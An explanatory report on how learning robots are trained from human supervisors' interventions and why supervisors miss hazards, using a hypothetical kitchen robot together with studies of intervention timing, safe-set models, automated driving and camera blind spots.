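# Hazards that human supervisors of learning robots fail to recognize

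## How robots learn from human interventions

Many robots that handle objects now learn partly from recordings of their own work. A human supervisor watches the robot and stops it or takes over the controls when something looks wrong. Engineers then retrain the robot's control program on the recording. This is called human-in-the-loop learning. The supervisor's interventions prevent accidents and also mark the parts of the recording where the robot needed correcting. A danger that the supervisor does not recognize goes unmarked. What the robot learns about that danger depends on how the recordings are made and what they contain.

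### Policies, imitation and reward

A robot's control program, which roboticists call a policy, maps what the robot senses to what it does next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop in which the policy runs. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, the policy selects an action, a controller turns that action into motor commands, and new sensor readings feed the next choice. This loop can run without changing the policy. Training changes the policy by using records of past behaviour to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

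*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a two-armed robot at the company Physical Intelligence. The robot's policy receives three camera images, the positions of the joints and grippers, and a written instruction such as "make me an espresso". It returns fifty joint and gripper commands a second. Policies like this, which turn images and language into movement, are called vision-language-action models.

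There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot with a remote control, and training adjusts the policy until, given the same observation, it tends to choose the person's action. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error which actions increase the total. Amin and colleagues subtract one point for each step and a large penalty if the attempt fails, so a quick success scores best. A person judges whether the attempt succeeded. Neither part of this reward measures how close the robot came to an accident.

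### Drift away from the demonstrations

Demonstrators are competent, so a policy trained only on their recordings learns mostly from the situations that competent handling leads to. When the policy makes a small error, the robot lands slightly outside those situations, where the policy has fewer examples and is more likely to err again. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a 2025 textbook, calls the mismatch "covariate shift" and the resulting build-up "compounding errors". *DART* (2017) recounts an early instance from self-driving, in which Pomerleau and colleagues found that their car would steer towards the edge of the road and could not recover. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot inserting a pod into a coffee machine, where a small deviation is enough to take the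 robot outside the demonstrated states.

If the policy cannot recover from errors, the number of wrong steps can grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose the policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step in familiar states, and that it never recovers from its first error, so every later step is wrong too. It will average about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the policy could recover from each error at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) states the general result that, in the worst case, imitation error grows with the square of the number of steps.

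That is a worst case, and many policies do better. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners have often found behaviour cloning effective, and reports that it solved the benchmarks then in common use. It also says those benchmarks failed to capture the problems of real applications, so success on them is only limited evidence that a robot will work well in a kitchen.

The standard remedy is to collect human guidance in the states that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues' version, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the current policy, asks an expert for the right action in each state the policy visits, adds the answers to the dataset, retrains, and repeats. According to *Revisiting DAgger*, this reduces the growth of the error from quadratic to linear. *DART* notes that human supervisors find it hard to give this kind of correction and that the robot has to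 visit potentially dangerous states during training. In a later variant, human-gated DAgger, the person watches and takes the controls only when a correction seems necessary, instead of giving an action for every state. Amin and colleagues use a form of this variant.

### One cycle of supervised running

In a hypothetical case, a home robot tidies a kitchen in the evening while a supervisor in another city watches only through the camera on the robot's head. The parts of this case are ordinary. For example, in 2020 Mandlekar and colleagues built a system that lets remote operators monitor a robot arm and take control of it.

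The robot acts first, and its policy often commits to a short burst of movement before taking in new sensor readings. On the robots that Wang, Li and colleagues ran at the company AGIBOT (*Learning While Deploying*, 2026), one burst covers 30 control steps and lasts a second.

In human-gated training, a supervisor watches the robot and decides when to intervene. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TimelyDAgger* that this requires continuous monitoring, and they are among the researchers who would rather have the robot call for help. When a person decides, the criterion is usually loose. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), which trains robots to fold clothes, the operator steps in when the policy enters an "unsafe, unstable, or clearly suboptimal state". Wang and colleagues call for intervention when the attempt requires correction "as judged by human". Both criteria depend on what the operator perceives.

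Say the robot tilts a cup too far over the worktop. The supervisor takes control, turns the cup upright, and hands control back. That is an intervention, a term that also covers simply stopping the robot. If the supervisor does nothing, the policy's action goes ahead, and the result is an unflagged step: a moment of autonomous running without an intervention. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write the arrangement as one formula:

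π(a | s) = I(s) · π_H(a | s) + (1 − I(s)) · π_R(a | s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, π_H is the human's way of choosing actions, and π_R is the robot's policy. I(s) is 1 when the human intervenes and 0 otherwise. It has no separate value for a supervisor who is unsure or looking at something else.

The timing of the supervisor's takeover also affects what a robot can learn from the recording. Zhao and colleagues observe that if the takeover comes late, the human's part of the recording begins only after the robot has gone off course, and may miss some of the behaviour the policy needed to learn.

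The system then stores the recording and retrains the policy on it. Amin and colleagues collect a batch of attempts and retrain from their original general-purpose model, which they found useful for preventing drift between rounds. Liu and colleagues keep the robot working under the latest finished policy while the next one trains. Wang and colleagues send an updated policy to every robot in the fleet after every 50 training steps. In all three systems, the robots then work under the new policy and the cycle repeats, though Liu and colleagues expect supervisors to intervene differently as the robot's behaviour changes.

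### What the log contains

A full record of one step would include the observation, the action the policy chose, the human's action if there was one, and an intervention flag, which is 1 if the human had control and 0 otherwise. Logs often hold less. Liu and colleagues save the state, the action, the reward, and a label for the step's origin (demonstration, robot or intervention). The saved action is the one the robot carried out, so during a takeover the log doesn't show what the policy would have done. Zhao and colleagues let the policy keep predicting actions during the first moments of a takeover, without executing them, so that they can compare its choices with the expert's.

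Some systems keep even less data. In its default mode, LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, adds only the stretches in which a human was correcting the robot to the dataset, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*.

Even when a log includes periods without intervention, it does not record why nobody intervened. A flag of 0 may mean that the supervisor looked closely and was satisfied. It may also mean that the supervisor saw something odd and let it pass, glanced away, could not see the problem, or saw it clearly but did not recognize it as a problem. These cases call for different safety responses, but the log records them all as 0. There may not even have been a supervisor. Amin and colleagues ran some of their attempts with an expert watching and others fully autonomously. Unless a log notes which attempts were supervised, the two kinds look the same whenever nobody intervened.

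The fields above also omit what was on the supervisor's screen, since the logged observation is the robot's. Wang and colleagues' robots carry one head camera and two wrist cameras, and if the kitchen robot has the same equipment, its log will contain two video streams that its supervisor never saw. How much the missing reason matters depends on whether the training method copies the unflagged actions, discards them or judges them by the outcome of the attempt.

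### How common this training is in 2026

Published work gives some idea of how widely these methods are used, but not of how many robots use them. The largest intervention-based system described here, from Wang and colleagues, used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves and brewing tea. Each online experiment took four hours and yielded about 60 robot-hours of data. The final policy averaged 95% across the tasks. On the four long tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations and 0.73 for human-gated DAgger, which also learns from interventions. Interventions therefore cannot account for the whole gain. Much of it seems to come from learning by reward on everything the robots did, including their unsupervised successes and failures, which makes the unflagged part of the log valuable to developers.

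Other recent papers treat the practice as established and try to improve it. *Training in Deployment* (2026), which updates the policy within the same working session, cites eleven works that improve some part of the procedure, such as the trigger for a takeover or the weight given to the data in training. *FailPoint-X* (2026) is a benchmark for learning from takeovers. In its experiments, takeover data made policies better at recovering from failure but somewhat worse at the ordinary task. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) applies takeover data to automated driving. Not all robots learn this way. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, operators reset the scene and labelled each outcome, but the robots learned from no actions except their own.

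The amount of human control varies widely. *HIL-SERL* (2024), a method that combines reinforcement learning with human corrections, reached near-perfect success on almost all its tasks after one to two and a half hours of real-world training. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it on five tasks of their own, where it needed an average human intervention rate of 54%, rising to 77% for folding a towel. Their own system hands most of the correcting to software and cut the human rate to 0.77%. This saves a lot of labour, but it also means that almost everything in the resulting record happened without human control.

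### Hazard, risk and harm in the kitchen

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes the definitions in ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety. Harm is "physical injury or damage to health", and a hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition shared by Electropedia (2013), an online dictionary of electrical terms. A condition that could cause harm is therefore a hazard even on the many occasions when it causes none.

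The kitchen robot meets three hazards in one evening, but its supervisor intervenes only once, because of the cup. Water drips from the worktop onto a power strip, which the robot's own arm hides from the head camera. The motor in the robot's elbow heats up gradually over the whole shift. While clearing bottles, the robot also puts an acidic descaler into a bucket that holds bleach, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The vocabulary of the IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, lists electric shock, fire and toxic hazards among its examples, and all three could occur in this kitchen.

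| Event | What the head camera shows | Robot's action | Human's action | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup tips over the worktop | The cup, tilting | Keeps tilting it | Turns it upright | 1 |
| Water reaches the power strip | The robot's arm, with the strip behind it | Wipes the worktop | None | 0 |
| Elbow motor heats up | An ordinary kitchen | Lifts a pan | None | 0 |
| Descaler meets bleach | The bottle and the bucket, in full view | Empties the bottle | None | 0 |

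Suppose nobody gets hurt because the water misses the sockets, the motor cools overnight, and the room is empty with a window open. By the ISO definition there was no harm, but there was a risk in every case, and the gas would probably have posed a high risk to anyone standing at the sink. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 to an attempt that ends in success and 0 to any other, so under that rule an attempt that leaves the kitchen tidy gets a 1 despite these risks. The robot's observations may not record the heat either. Amin and colleagues list camera images and joint and gripper positions as their policy's inputs, and a kitchen robot with the same inputs would have no temperature reading to learn from.

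## What counts as a missed hazard, and what prompts people to intervene

The kitchen robot's supervisor did not intervene in three hazards: the water at the power strip, the overheating elbow motor, and the descaler going into the bleach. A flag of 0 records that nobody intervened, but not why. It therefore helps to decide which moments flagged 0 count as missed hazards, and which only look like them in the record, before asking what a robot learns from them.

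### Missed hazards and four lookalikes

A missed hazard is a hazard that draws no intervention because the supervisor does not perceive it as one. The supervisor is watching and has time to stop the robot or take control, but believes that nothing dangerous is happening. Four other situations can leave the same trace in a log.

Supervisors sometimes see a danger and tolerate it. Some models of human behaviour assume this. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), the simulated supervisor intervenes only once the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. Real people also tolerate errors for other reasons. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) had 28 people work with a robot arm that made planned mistakes. Two participants noticed mistakes but were reluctant to report them. One had not meant to report a mistake because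 they doubted that the robot could fix it, and the other said, "I feel uncomfortable saying that it did something wrong".

A supervisor may also see the danger too late to prevent harm by stepping in. The log may then show a 1 that starts a few seconds after it was needed, or no 1 at all if the episode is already over. A supervisor may also look away and miss a danger they would have recognized if they had been watching the screen. Finally, a supervisor may see the danger in time but have no way to act on it.

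The table gives a test question for each case, with a version of the kitchen evening in which the answer is yes.

| Case | Test question | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | While watching, with time left to act, did the supervisor believe that nothing was dangerous? | Watches the descaler go into the bucket and sees ordinary cleaning |
| Danger tolerated | Would the supervisor have called it dangerous if asked at that moment? | Sees water creeping towards the power strip and lets the robot finish wiping |
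| Seen too late | Did the supervisor recognize the danger only when intervening could no longer prevent it? | Reads the word "bleach" on the bucket when the bottle is already empty |
| Looked away | Would the same supervisor have recognized it with eyes on the screen? | Knows the two liquids must not mix, but was answering a message |
| No means to act | Would the supervisor have intervened with a working control? | Sees a temperature warning for the elbow motor, but the control link is down |

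In the evening as first described, all three unflagged events count as missed hazards because the supervisor was watching, had time to intervene, and saw nothing wrong. The supervisor missed the water at the power strip and the motor's heat because the camera did not show them. The descaler was in plain view, but the supervisor did not know what it would do.

The distinction matters because the remedies are very different. Clearer rules might help when supervisors tolerate a danger, and an earlier alarm might help when they see it too late. Shorter shifts help supervisors who look away, and a better control link helps those who cannot act. None of these would have made this supervisor stop the robot from pouring descaler into bleach.

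It is sometimes unclear whether a supervisor missed a hazard. A supervisor who briefly wonders about the bucket and then dismisses the thought has noticed something, but perhaps not a hazard. The test also relies on the supervisor's own answers, which are best collected soon, because someone who has since read about chlorine gas may sincerely remember doubts they never had.

### From sign to intervention

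An intervention by a supervisor who is watching depends on four steps. A sign of the hazard must reach the supervisor through a camera, a gauge or a sound, and the supervisor must then notice it, judge it dangerous and act in time. The probability of completing all four steps is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the sign reaches the supervisor with probability 0.9, that the supervisor notices it with probability 0.8, and that the supervisor judges it dangerous with probability 0.5. The product of these three is the recognition probability, r, the chance that the supervisor perceives the hazard as a hazard while there is still time to act:

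r = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

If the supervisor then acts in time on nine out of ten recognized hazards, the chance of an intervention is 0.36 × 0.9, or about 0.32.

It is easier to see where the losses fall with a thousand hazards. The sign of 100 never reaches the supervisor. Another 180 reach the supervisor, who does not notice them. The supervisor notices 360 more and thinks them harmless. That leaves 360 recognized hazards, of which 324 lead to an intervention and 36 do not, because the supervisor tolerates the danger, lacks the means to act, or moves too slowly. So 676 hazards pass without a timely intervention, and in 640 of them the supervisor did not recognize the danger in time. (A few of those 640 may be dangers that the supervisor recognized too late, since r counts only recognition that leaves time to act.)

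With these numbers, perfect camera coverage would raise r only from 0.36 to 0.40, while perfect noticing would raise it to 0.45 and perfect judgement to 0.72. The numbers are invented, and the real probabilities vary from hazard to hazard. For the power strip behind the robot's arm, the probability that the camera shows the hazard is close to zero, and no amount of safety training for the supervisor would make up for that.

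Time spent looking away reduces the chance of an intervention further. If the supervisor watches each of two robots half the time, the chance falls from about 0.32 to about 0.16.

An average r can also mislead. Suppose two groups of supervisors both have an average r of 0.36 for descaler and bleach. In the first group, every supervisor has an independent 36% chance of recognizing the danger each time, so the chance that one of them misses it five evenings in a row is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. In the second group, half the supervisors know that the mixture releases chlorine and recognize the danger 72% of the time, while the other half don't know and never recognize it. The chance that a randomly chosen supervisor from this group misses it five times in a row is about 50%. For a robot that keeps working under the same person, the second case is much worse. It is probably also more realistic when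 supervisors miss the hazard because they lack knowledge, since someone who doesn't know about the reaction one day is unlikely to know about it the next.

### The states a supervisor believes to be safe

Control theory can describe the judging step more exactly, at least for collisions. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) starts with a set K of states that must never occur, such as a robot overlapping an obstacle. From some states outside K, no steering can guarantee that the robot stays out of K. The remaining states outside K make up the true safe set, Ω.

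Calculating Ω requires a model of how the robot moves. A human supervisor also has a model, an intuitive sense of how fast the robot turns or stops, but it may be wrong. For the same obstacles, this model gives a different set, Ω_S, which contains the states the supervisor believes are safe. The supervisor intervenes only when the robot reaches the edge of Ω_S.

In symbols, let V(x) be a number that is positive when the robot in state x can be sure of avoiding the obstacles and negative when it cannot. Let V_S(x) be the supervisor's version of that number, and let μ be a margin of caution. Then

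Ω = {x : V(x) ≥ 0} and Ω_S = {x : V_S(x) ≥ μ}

People are not perfectly consistent, so McPherson and colleagues add random noise to the level at which the supervisor steps in.

Missed hazards are the states inside Ω_S but outside Ω, which the supervisor wrongly believes to be safe. States inside Ω but outside Ω_S lead to unnecessary interventions.

The simulated robots in the 2018 experiment move at a speed of 3 units and turn at a rate of at most 1, so the tightest circle they can drive has a radius of 3. A robot heading straight for a long wall therefore has to start turning at least 3 units away. Suppose a supervisor believes that the robot can turn twice as sharply, and so that 1.5 units of room is enough. Between 3 and 1.5 units from the wall, the robot can no longer avoid it by steering, but the supervisor misses the hazard and still thinks the robot is safe. At 1.5 units the supervisor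 sees the danger and takes control, but it is too late.

McPherson and colleagues rule this case out by assuming a conservative supervisor, one whose Ω_S lies entirely within Ω. When they fitted the model to real people, they excluded subjects whose fitted sets violated this assumption. That made sense for their goal of reducing needless interventions. Robots that kept to each person's own safe set drew an average of 7.3 needless interventions per trial, compared with 12.5 for robots that used the true set. But excluding those subjects means the experiment cannot show how many people overestimate what a robot can do.

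People may sometimes have intervened late. Each participant drove the simulated robot for a minute, then watched it approach obstacles and chose when to step in. Of the 440 interventions analysed, 397 came while the robot was still inside the true safe set, and the other 43, about one in ten, came after it had left. The model treats these 43 as noise, such as a slow reaction. Since these people did intervene, their cases are better described as danger seen too late than as missed hazards.

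The model's second limit, which matters more for the kitchen, is that the supervisor and the engineer share the same set K, so they may disagree about how the robot moves but never about which outcomes are bad. The supervisor who watches descaler go into bleach is wrong about which outcomes are bad. That person's K contains broken cups and burnt hands but not chlorine, so Ω_S has no edge near the bucket. A more cautious person with the same K and a larger μ would keep the robot further from the cups and the stove, but would still let it empty the bottle.

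Where engineers can compute Ω, they could in principle measure the missed region directly. They would fit Ω_S to a supervisor's interventions, without assuming that Ω_S lies inside Ω, and then compare the two. This is feasible for robots avoiding obstacles on a screen, but nobody has a complete list of what belongs in K for a kitchen.

### Stalled progress, nearby obstacles and visible mistakes

In the safe-set model, danger prompts people to intervene. Recordings of people supervising robots that are still learning suggest that a robot's lack of progress may be a more common trigger.

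*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three handling tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. All eight were familiar with operating robots remotely. They watched one camera view of the workspace and one of the gripper, and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate a value for every state. The value is higher the sooner a very good policy could finish the task from that state.

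They then compared the moments when people took over with the moments when they did not. Judged by the reference policy, the robot's actions were about equally good in both. The preceding steps did differ, with the value levelling off or dropping over a run of steps before takeovers. People seem to have reacted more to a stretch without progress than to any single bad move. This pattern held for all eight participants and all three tasks.

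The researchers turned this effect into a rule that predicts an intervention whenever the value has risen too little over a short window. On recordings not used for tuning, the rule flagged 61% of the steps at which people were intervening, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were interventions. Random guessing at the actual intervention rate would have scored 8.4% on both measures, and a rule based on bad individual actions scored 45% and 11%. Lack of progress is therefore a better predictor than the alternatives tested, but still a weak one, and about four in ten intervention steps came without a stall as the rule defines it.

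Two features of the set-up favour the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues say participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the experimenters gave participants the same criteria, the finding partly reflects the instructions. The measure was also based on a reward for finishing the task, so a robot that finished dangerously would have scored as well as one that finished safely. The analysis therefore could not have detected a response to danger itself.

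*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators at the Australian research agency CSIRO. Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel maps and were asked to help it cover as much ground as possible. They saw a growing 3D map, the robot's camera feeds and its status messages, and they could intervene once per map by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened.

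Novices intervened significantly earlier than either of the other groups, citing obvious cues: the robot had stopped, was close to a wall, or was returning to areas it had already covered. Experienced operators tended to wait and see whether the robot would recover on its own. One participant with intermediate experience described a personal rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds once the robot was stuck, because it sometimes freed itself. This participant saw the problem and tolerated it, so a log would show 10 to 20 seconds of unflagged steps.

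People who intervened early did not necessarily understand the situation better. On one map, novices and intermediates directed the robot into a narrow tunnel without realizing it would cause trouble. The area a robot covered after a novice intervened was not significantly different from the area covered by a robot left alone. Yet novices were the most confident group, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for intermediates, though only 19 of the 27 participants gave complete ratings. Supervisors' confidence would therefore be a poor guide to what they miss.

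People's faces also react quickly to visible mistakes. For *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) filmed people who believed they had just taught a robot arm a task. Among the 19 people whose recordings the researchers used to train an error detector, faces began to change an average of half a second after the arm dropped a box. In a smaller follow-up, five people saw mistakes such as a pipe going into the wrong bin or the arm hitting a bin. They first reacted an average of 0.02 seconds before a person coding the video was certain that a mistake was under way, but the timing varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds. Some reactions probably came early because most of these mistakes unfolded gradually, so onlookers could see them coming.

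People may change expression well before they intervene. Of the 23 people who saw the box fall, two showed no visible reaction and are excluded from the half-second average. In the 2025 experiment by Stiber and colleagues, people who had to report mistakes aloud took an average of 11.2 seconds after a mistake to do so during a joint assembly task, and 6.7 seconds while directing the robot to pack boxes. These times come from different people doing different tasks, so subtracting one set from another would be meaningless. But they suggest that much of the delay before an intervention can come after the person has noticed something, which is a good reason to treat noticing and acting as separate steps.

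The 2025 figures also leave out mistakes that nobody saw. The researchers calculated the share of errors detected from the errors participants said they had observed, and they excluded anyone who reported none. In both this study and the safe-set experiment, the researchers were not looking for missed hazards and excluded the people who would have been most informative about them.

### Hazards that leave the task on course

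If stalls, visible mistakes and nearness to obstacles are what prompt people to step in, a hazard that involves none of these should give a supervisor little reason to intervene. All three unflagged hazards in the kitchen are of this sort. The robot wipes the worktop smoothly while water runs towards the power strip behind its arm. It lifts the pan normally while its elbow overheats. It empties the bottle of descaler smoothly, and the task called for an empty bottle, so anyone judging by progress would think the robot was doing well.

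This is an inference, and the evidence for it is incomplete because none of these experiments included a hazard separate from failure at the task. In the Q-OIL recordings, the worst that could happen was that the arm failed to complete its task. In the tunnels, the robot got stuck or wasted time. The mistakes in the studies of facial reactions were drops, collisions and wrong choices, all of which visibly spoiled the task. The experiments therefore did not measure how many participants would notice a danger that did not visibly affect the task.

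The third tunnel map is the closest thing to a test. The robot came to a halt on the other three maps, but on this one it kept moving and, near the end, turned into a long tunnel it had already explored when a shorter, unexplored one was available. According to Jiang and colleagues, only a few participants recognized and corrected the poor choice. This fits the inference that people leave a robot alone when it looks busy. Another possible explanation is that some participants may never have seen the choice, because it came late and each run ended as soon as a participant intervened for any reason. The mistake was also only inefficient, and people might watch more carefully if they thought something could catch fire.

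Other results count against the simplest version of the inference, in which only stalls matter. In the safe-set experiment, the robots drove at a constant speed and never stalled. People still intervened when they saw a robot heading for something they knew to be dangerous, and nine times out of ten they did so while it could still have avoided the obstacle. Some novices in the tunnels also gave nearness to a wall as a reason for intervening. So people can intervene even when a robot is making good progress, if they can see the danger and already think of it as one.

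In the tunnels, the novices intervened sooner than anyone else, which also counts against the more general suspicion that untrained people always intervene too little. Laypeople therefore shouldn't be assigned a low r for every hazard. Their r is more likely to be high for dangers that look familiar, such as a robot about to hit a wall, and low for dangers that require specialist knowledge. A cautious novice's log might then contain plenty of interventions, which would make the supervision look thorough, but only zeros around the bleach.

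In the kitchen, then, supervisors are likely to step in when the robot gets stuck, makes a visible mistake, or approaches something they already regard as dangerous. The descaler gives them none of these reasons to step in unless they know the chemistry and so recognize the danger.

### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

Road research shows more clearly that looking at a danger is not enough. Its participants were supervising cars, so the findings apply only by analogy to robots that learn from interventions.

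*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car that steered and braked itself very reliably for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car (an inflatable dummy) or a garbage bag in the road. The automation did not respond to the object. Of the 76 drivers who faced this situation, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes.

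Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the recordings of the same 76 drivers. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, but the vehicle in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before the car would reach it. The experimenters had told all the drivers that the system had limits and that objects in the lane might require them to intervene, and 60 had received classroom training on this. Some of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, but requiring drivers to keep their hands on it made no difference to how they responded.

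Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said that they either had not realized they needed to do something or had realized it too late. The 77% combines two of the cases in the table above, so we cannot tell how many of these crashes began with a hazard that the driver missed. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, but they gave that rating after hitting a garbage bag, which may well have affected their answers.

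These drivers were looking straight at the stationary car, and presumably knew that one stopped in the lane is dangerous in general. They failed to judge that this car, at this moment, required them to act. This error is slightly different from the one in the kitchen, and is on the border between missing a hazard and tolerating one. The kitchen equivalent would be a supervisor who knows about chlorine and watches the robot pick up the descaler, but assumes that the manufacturer must have programmed it not to pour. If that happened, the log would again show a 0.

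A more recent driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, is consistent with this. People supervising an automated car made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people driving themselves, and were closer to a collision by then. The study found no consistent difference in how soon the two groups first looked at the hazard, so the extra delay seems to have arisen between looking and acting.

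The drivers' task was harder than that of a person supervising a kitchen robot in one respect, because they had only about three seconds to react after the object reappeared, which is less time than it takes to pour out a bottle of descaler. It was easier in other respects. The drivers were sitting in the car with their own safety at stake and a full view of the road, and any driver would have recognized the object. They also found out immediately that they had been wrong. A remote supervisor whose robot fills an empty kitchen with chlorine may never find out, and so has reason to trust the robot a little more the next evening.

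## Dangers that the operator's view does not show

The kitchen robot's head camera did not show its supervisor the water at the power strip or the heat in the elbow motor. A camera image can fail to show a hazard in three ways. The hazard may be outside the frame or behind an object. It may be in view but look exactly like something harmless, as a hot motor looks like a cold one. Or the image may lack the depth or detail needed to show the hazard, or arrive too late for the supervisor to act.

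### Out of view, without a visible sign, or too late

In *Conveying Surroundings Information of a Robot End-Effector by Adjusting Controller Button Stiffness*, Avila Campos, Konyo and colleagues (2024) note that a remotely controlled arm tends to block the operator's view when it reaches for an object. The kitchen robot's arm hides the power strip behind it in this way. They add that if a robot cannot sense its own posture, an unnoticed collision makes its estimate of its position less accurate, so one collision could lead to another. Extra cameras would show the operator more, but the researchers warn that they also increase mental load and can make performance worse.

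Extra cameras do not help when a danger cannot be seen. Contact force is the best-measured example. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), an experienced operator used a robot arm to try to open a door 30 times under each of two kinds of control. Position control drives the hand stiffly towards the commanded position, while force control lets it give way. The operator succeeded in 83% of attempts under position control and 100% under force control. In representative runs, the peak force on the robot's hand was 120.5 newtons (N) under position control and 34.6 N under force control, roughly the weights of 12 kg and 3.5 kg. For wiping a whiteboard, the peaks were 94.4 N and 29.2 N.

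Most of the stiff attempts succeeded, so a supervisor who watched only whether the door opened would usually have had no reason to step in. A threefold difference in force may not change much of what a supervisor sees. The team did not test whether onlookers could tell the two kinds of run apart, though, and some might have noticed a shudder in the arm.

Heat and voltage should be at least as hard to see, although this is an inference from everyday physics, not from robot experiments. An elbow motor at 90 °C looks like one at 30 °C, and a metal worktop looks the same after a damaged cable makes it live. Recordings of people also fail to show some physical quantities. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train robot hands on motion capture and reconstructed video, and state that contact forces are not observable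 in their demonstrations.

Some dangers have a visible sign that does not show up in the camera image. A single flat image gives little information about depth, which Avila Campos and colleagues name as a second problem for remote operators. They propose stiffening the triggers of a game controller as the robot's gripper nears an object, but they tried this only in simulation and give no measurements. In *Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators*, Yamane, Li and colleagues (2026) tested trained policies on picking up blocks between 10 and 50 mm wide with two robot arms. The camera looked down from above, which made the width of a block hard to judge. A policy without force readings picked up none of the 10 mm and 20 mm blocks in ten attempts, while a policy with force readings picked up all ten. A person might have judged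 the widths better than the policy did, but would have had to work from the same poor angle.

The supervisor's camera image can be too coarse to show a small hazard. If an image 640 pixels wide covers two metres of kitchen, each pixel covers about 3 mm. A 1 mm split in a cable's insulation is then narrower than a pixel, and the supervisor is unlikely to see it however long they look.

Delay makes the picture out of date. Avila Campos and colleagues calculate the distance a robot moves during a delay as its speed multiplied by the delay. At half a metre a second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot's hand is 10 cm further on than the screen shows. The Maniformer team measured the effect of delay on people driving a simulated robot, with ten trials in each condition. Operators took an average of about 13 seconds to reach a 2 cm target with no added delay, 26 seconds with an extra 0.2 seconds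 of delay, and 62 seconds with an extra 0.8 seconds. They overshot, waited for the picture to catch up, and corrected.

Those times do not measure how often a watching supervisor would fail to recognize a hazard. A delayed picture probably causes supervisors to see dangers too late more often than it causes them to miss dangers entirely. The delay may also be hard to find, since the team observed signal filters that took less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but delayed the robot's response by over 200 milliseconds at some speeds of movement.

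### Pulling objects from a crowded cabinet

When a robot reaches into a full cupboard, it presses on objects its camera cannot see, and the camera could not show the force even if they were in view. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a robot that had two minutes to find the one red object among 25 to 28 obstacles on a 38 by 53 cm cabinet shelf, attach a suction cup to it, and bring it out. Objects covered between 42% and 52% of the shelf, so the robot could almost never reach in without touching something and had to push gently.

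The robot's only camera was mounted on the slender tool at the end of its arm and faced forward. When objects jammed against a wall of the cabinet, force could build up on the side of the tool without showing in the image. The researchers fitted touch sensors to both sides of the tool and estimated the total force on it from the torques in the arm's joints.

They then needed to know how much force was too much. To find out, they drove the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box, three times each, until the cup cracked or the cardboard buckled or tore. They took the highest forces from each trial, averaged them, and rounded up. The result was a limit of 6 N at any single point on the touch sensors and 26 N for the total force. Because the policy needed 0.8 seconds to react to a contact, they expressed the limits as impulses, which are forces multiplied by time:

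6 N × 0.8 s = 4.8 N·s at a single point

26 N × 0.8 s = 20.8 N·s in total

A contact that stayed at 6 N would reach the first limit in 0.8 seconds. Both limits were necessary because each measurement was incomplete. The force at a single point matters most for damage, but the touch sensors did not cover the whole arm. Joint torque measurements could detect contacts elsewhere, but could not distinguish a force on one object from the same force spread over several.

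An operator demonstrated the task from a screen, with no outside view of the cabinet. The screen showed the camera picture, the touch readings, whether the suction cup was holding an object, and a force warning. The warning had separate areas for left, right and total force. Each area went from black to white as the force rose to 80% of its limit and then turned red, which happened at about 5 N on one side or about 21 N in total. The researchers adjusted the warning by trial and error to give the operator enough time to react without going off during necessary pushes. If the operator exceeded an impulse limit, the demonstration ended and the operator had to repeat that scene.

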